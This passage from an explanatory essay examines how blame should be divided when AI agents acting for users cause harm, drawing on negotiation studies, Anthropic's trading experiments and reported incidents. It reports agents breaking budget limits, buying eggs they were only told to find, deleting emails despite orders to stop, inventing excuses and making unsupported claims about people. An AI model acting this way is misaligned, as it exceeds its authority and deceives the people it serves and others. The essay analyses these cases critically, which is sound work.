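Users may also choose bad limits. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal information an AI assistant could share in various situations. The participants often allowed too much or too little. Similarly, a cautious customer might set a spending limit of $600 and lose a good offer at $650, while an impatient one might set it at $5,000 to avoid interruptions.

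Software could suggest a limit based on the user's earlier choices. Wu and colleagues built a system that correctly predicted people's data-sharing decisions 85% of the time. But it learned from answers people gave in a study, rather than from buttons they tapped in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline. A system that learned from those approvals could turn a bad habit into a permanent rule.

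### Reading the terms back

An agent can also read the terms back before it commits the user, as Grok Bot did when it asked Peter Yang to approve Comcast's final offer. The European Law Institute's confirmation step could work the same way. The duty to read then makes much more sense, because the user is approving words that already exist. If the agent says the repair costs $1,400 and the customer replies "yes" without listening, the customer has a far weaker excuse than one who said "yes" before the terms existed.

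A single confirmation at the end would interrupt the user less often than a prompt for every step, but it may come too late to correct an early mistake. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result. On a phone call, repeated pauses would annoy the receptionist. The agent could reasonably pause only before committing the user to a payment or a date.

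These experiments mostly tested single actions, such as running a command, sending a file or buying a lounge pass, and none tested an open-ended conversation. Participants who approved a call to the airport didn't have to judge anything the assistant said during the call. The results therefore can't show how often users would notice that a call prompt lacked a price limit, or how carefully they would listen when an agent read back the terms of a deal.

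## Whether the user could foresee the words, and when blame follows

Even a user who reads every prompt has to guess what the agent will say once somebody answers the phone. If a bad result was easy to predict and prevent, most people would blame the user for it. If the user couldn't have predicted it, or couldn't have prevented it, blame seems unfair, even if they still have to pay. What a reasonable user would expect also matters in a negligence claim and under UNCITRAL's article 8 on unexpected actions.

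That depends partly on how agents actually behave, and several research groups have let them bargain to find out.

### Agents that bargain with a budget

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected details of 100 real products, including cars, electronics and homes, and had AI agents haggle over a sample of 50. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds. The buyer's agent had a clear instruction to accept a deal only if it was within the budget.

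The researchers tested nine models, each of which bought from and sold to all the others. As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5 went over budget most often, in 11.8% and 6.3% of cases. The other seven did so in between 0.4% and 4.8%. Better negotiators didn't necessarily overspend less. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall but overspent in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

The agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. Some of these budgets were 20% below the seller's own cost, so no sensible deal was possible. An agent is therefore less likely to overspend than these averages suggest if the user sets a realistic budget, and more likely to if the user insists on an impossible bargain.

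Suppose an agent breaks its user's spending limit in 2% of calls. A car owner who makes one call a year can reasonably expect it to go well. Over 50 calls, the chance of at least one violation is about 64% (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). A delivery firm that makes 1,000 calls should expect about 20 violations. The firm can't foresee which calls will go wrong, but it can foresee that the agent will overspend on some of them.

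A generous limit can lead an agent to overpay. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, the weaker models sometimes paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction not to unless necessary. Buyers' agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budgets. If the garage's customer had typed "no more than $1,400" to be on the safe side, they might well have paid close to $1,400 for a $600 job.

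All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a later study of bargaining in supply chains, found that more capable models more reliably avoid contracts that leave their own side worse off than no deal would. That is encouraging, but an agent can avoid such contracts and still disobey its user. At $1,400, the user may still be better off than with no brakes, even though the agent ignored the quote.

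### Agents that trade for colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was closer to ordinary life. The company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded with each other for a week without needing anyone to approve a deal. The agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

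The company ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

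The participants didn't notice that a weaker agent had cost them money. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and of Opus's at 4.05. People usually learn what to expect from an assistant by seeing how its work turns out, but these users could see the results and still missed the difference. A user who has made several calls without complaint may therefore know less about their agent than they think.

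Some of the agents also made things up. One, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had been slow to reply because it was moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. Nobody could have predicted that excuse, and it did no harm. Another participant, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. While haggling over the bike, this agent claimed to have walked so far that its boots had holes in them. Rowan couldn't have predicted the detail about the boots, but could easily have foreseen a hard-luck story, because the agent needed one to play the part.

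Another agent bought its user the exact snowboard they already owned. It knew little about what the user had at home and couldn't ask. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, agents traded books for employees after a chat of about five minutes. In rankings of ten books, an agent agreed with its user about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly.

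A user who says very little should therefore expect the agent to guess. But saying more has a limited effect. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, and in *Project Swap* the choice of model, which the provider usually makes, affected the results of negotiations more than the instructions did.

Newer models still cause problems for other people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, November 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba as agents, each acting for a different simulated user. The users had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, although this varied greatly between models and tasks. One remedy that didn't depend on the agents' judgement was software that blocked them from placing a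 group order until they had read their messages. This rescued more failed orders than running the task again.

None of these experiments measured how often a telephone agent breaks a limit or slanders a stranger. Only the provider can measure that risk, so a user can hardly foresee it.

### The $31 eggs and the deleted email

In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address, and it needed his logins for grocery delivery services to search. According to his column, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, in under ten minutes it had bought a dozen eggs and paid someone to deliver them, for a total of $31.

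Fowler had asked Operator to find eggs, not to buy them. OpenAI told The Washington Post that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why it occasionally didn't ask for confirmation. A $15 spending limit enforced by ordinary software would have prevented this purchase, but not an equally unwanted one at $6. Withholding the logins would have prevented both purchases, but also the search. Fowler needed a way to let the agent look at prices without letting it pay, and only OpenAI or the grocery services could have provided that.

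Yan mentions a 2026 case in which the user had been more explicit. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

She had already given the obvious instruction, so adding "never delete anything" would only have given the agent another instruction to ignore. An email permission that let the agent read and sort messages but not delete them would have worked much better. As Yan points out, a plain-language instruction isn't necessarily enforced. As a safety researcher, she was more likely than most people to know this, so perhaps she could have foreseen the danger. But her expertise gave her no more control over the agent once it was running.

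Neither of these users had agreed to the action that went wrong. The garage's customer did say "yes" to a call whose whole purpose was to reach an agreement, and did less than either of them to limit it. But Fowler's experience suggests that people reasonably expect an agent to check again before it spends their money.

### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that a person is to blame for a result only if they knew what they were doing, or could have found out, and had enough control to do something else. Someone who serves a guest a dish containing nuts isn't to blame for the allergic reaction if the guest never mentioned an allergy. Someone who knows about the allergy but can't cross the room before the guest takes a bite isn't to blame either.

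In the garage example, the user comes closest to meeting both conditions on the price. They knew the garage would name one, had a figure in mind, and could have typed it in seconds. On the warranty, they may have known that language models invent facts, but they had no particular reason to expect that on this call, and telling the agent to stick to the truth might not have worked.

A user can specify a price, but hardly anyone would think to forbid the accusation against the previous garage. Users can't list every sentence the agent shouldn't say.

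It is also hard to blame anyone else for the accusation. The provider's engineers had never heard of the previous garage, and a program with no understanding of what it did can hardly deserve blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap". He argued that the makers and users of machines that learn can't always predict or control what the machines will do. It would then be unjust to hold them responsible, but there is nobody else to hold responsible.

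The gap concerns blame, so the previous garage could still be compensated. For example, the argument for charging whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. But people who have been slandered often want somebody to admit fault as well as pay, so an insurer's payment may not satisfy them.

The gap may also be narrower than Matthias feared, depending on how precisely someone has to foresee a result. No engineer could predict a remark about faked inspection reports. But now that researchers have published tests in which agents make unsupported claims about other people, a provider can predict that some of its agents will do the same. A provider that can reduce this risk and doesn't try meets both conditions for blame. This reasoning doesn't apply to most users, who don't read such research and can't retrain the model.

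### Blame for an earlier choice

A common reply to the responsibility gap is that people can deserve blame for something they didn't control if an earlier choice of theirs led to it. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame them because they chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this "tracing". Similarly, a user may have had no control over the call but have chosen, a few minutes earlier, to approve a negotiation without any limits.

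The reply works only if the person could have foreseen the danger when they made the earlier choice. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas gave examples where this is doubtful, including a manager whose rudeness grew out of choices he made as a teenager. Everyone knows that drinking makes driving dangerous, but far fewer people know that saying "yes" to a phone call might lead to a false accusation. That makes it hard to trace the accusation back to a careless approval. The $1,400 is much easier to trace, because anyone who lets somebody else negotiate without a limit can see they might overpay.

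Even then, the user may not deserve much blame. Suppose two users approve the same prompt with no price limit, and one agent books the repair for $620 and the other for $1,400. Both users took the same risk, so if they are to blame for the approval, they are equally to blame, even though only one has a large bill. And we don't usually think badly of someone whose agent went $20 over a quote.

Tracing works better for the person whose agent attacked Shambaugh, since a harmful post was a fairly obvious risk of letting it blog unsupervised.

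What a user can foresee also changes with experience. Desai and Riedl mention the head of a company that used AI tools to handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, though he may not have deserved blame for the errors, and he kept testing the software to prevent more. If he had kept running it without testing it, the later errors would have been much more clearly his fault.

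### Vague goals and explicit rules

Sometimes a user leaves the details to the agent because they would rather not know them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025).

In the first study, 597 people did a task with ten die rolls. They earned one US cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying. Some people reported the numbers themselves, and others gave instructions to a machine that reported for them.

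| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People using explicit rules had to write something like "if I roll a two, report a six" to cheat, while those using the dial could ask for profit and let the machine produce the false reports. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people don't have to see themselves as dishonest. The results were almost the same in a second study, where people could choose whether to use the machine.

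The 15% figure slightly overstates dishonesty because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who turned it at random would have looked dishonest six times out of seven. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers, so the scoring doesn't explain the pattern.

In a third study, which is closer to the way people use AI agents, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for a human helper and for a language model. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent raters judged that 40% did. By either measure, people asked for far less cheating than with the dial, and there was no evidence that they asked for more from the model than from the human. Writing an informal instruction to an AI agent therefore doesn't by itself suggest bad intentions.

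The human and AI helpers behaved very differently, though. When an instruction called for cheating on every roll, about half of the humans refused, even though they would earn more by complying. The language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Specific prohibitions reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, if a user hints that a small lie about the warranty would be useful, an agent may go along without the moral objection a friend would have.

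The garage's customer gave a brief answer mainly because the agent had asked a yes-or-no question. They didn't choose the word "arrange", and nothing suggests that they wanted the agent to lie. A user who writes "get the price down, and I don't need to know how" is acting much more like someone who turns the dial to profit. That instruction is longer than "yes", so we can't tell an innocent user from a devious one by the length of what they write.

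A more useful test would be to imagine the user's reaction if the agent had described its plan beforehand. If it had asked "Shall I tell them that the car is under warranty?", a user who was merely being brief would have said no, while one who was being deliberately vague would have preferred not to be asked. Nobody can run this test after the call, but what the user does next is some evidence. Someone who reads about the invented warranty in the transcript and phones the garage to correct it probably never wanted the lie.

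Users who are deliberately vague also can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know what the agent would say. They chose not to know because they expected to benefit. That deserves more blame than forgetting to set a limit, even if the resulting lie harms the garage less than an unwanted booking would.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, who had little control over it. This protects the system and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

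One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that normally flew itself. They made serious mistakes, but blaming the crash on pilot error alone ignores that the automation had left them with little practice at flying manually and little time to understand what had happened.

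An approval prompt can put a user in much the same position. It records that a human said "yes" just before the harm, but not the provider's decision to leave out a price check. The provider can point to that "yes" even though it is weak evidence that the user was in control if people approve nearly every prompt they see.

The comparison is limited because the pilots had to use the aircraft their employer gave them, while the garage's customer chose to use an agent and could have made the call personally. That choice is a good reason for the customer to bear some of the cost, but it doesn't show that the customer could have stopped the agent from accusing another business of fraud.

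### Whom observers blame

If Elish is right, people who hear about an AI agent's misconduct should tend to blame the user. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much blame each party deserved in invented cases where an AI system hacked bank accounts. About 160 people took part in the study that varied what the user had asked for.

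| What happened before the AI hacked the accounts | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told it to make money by hacking them | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| It chose both the goal and the hacking itself | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants cared about who chose the method. In the second case, which most resembles an open-ended approval, they blamed the AI considerably more than the user.

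The third case gives Elish more support. The user hadn't asked for money or for anything harmful, yet participants blamed them almost as much as the user who had set the goal. Some people may think that anyone who uses a powerful AI system deserves some of the blame for what it does. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack the accounts. The human received about 94 points of blame, about 20 more than the AI had received for the same choice.

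No user in these cases had approved a proposed action. A "yes" to "Shall I call the garage and arrange the brake repair?" sets a goal and leaves the method open, so observers might treat it much like the second case. A "yes" after the agent has read back the $1,400 is closer to the first, because the user then knows what they are agreeing to. This is a guess, because people may give more weight to an explicit approval than to an instruction.

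Another study added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer had failed to run safety tests that could have predicted the problem. Participants then judged the user less severely than when the story didn't mention a developer, although the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. Mentioning the developer made little difference to how they judged the AI. A user who wants to avoid being blamed for the provider's decisions therefore has reason to make sure people hear about them.

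*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) found a similar reluctance to blame users in a study of chatbots that manipulate people. When a chatbot presented itself as an authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When it hid its reasoning, 13 named the model, 11 the company and two the user. But those users were the people being manipulated, whereas the garage's customer had sent an agent to deal with someone else.

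Observers' judgements can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Carro and Lagnado retold the story of the user who only asked for money, but described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The average blame assigned to the user fell from about 50 points to 28, although the user had done exactly the same thing. A jury that heard separately about the garage agent's language model, voice software and calling tool might blame the customer less than one that heard only about "the customer's AI assistant".
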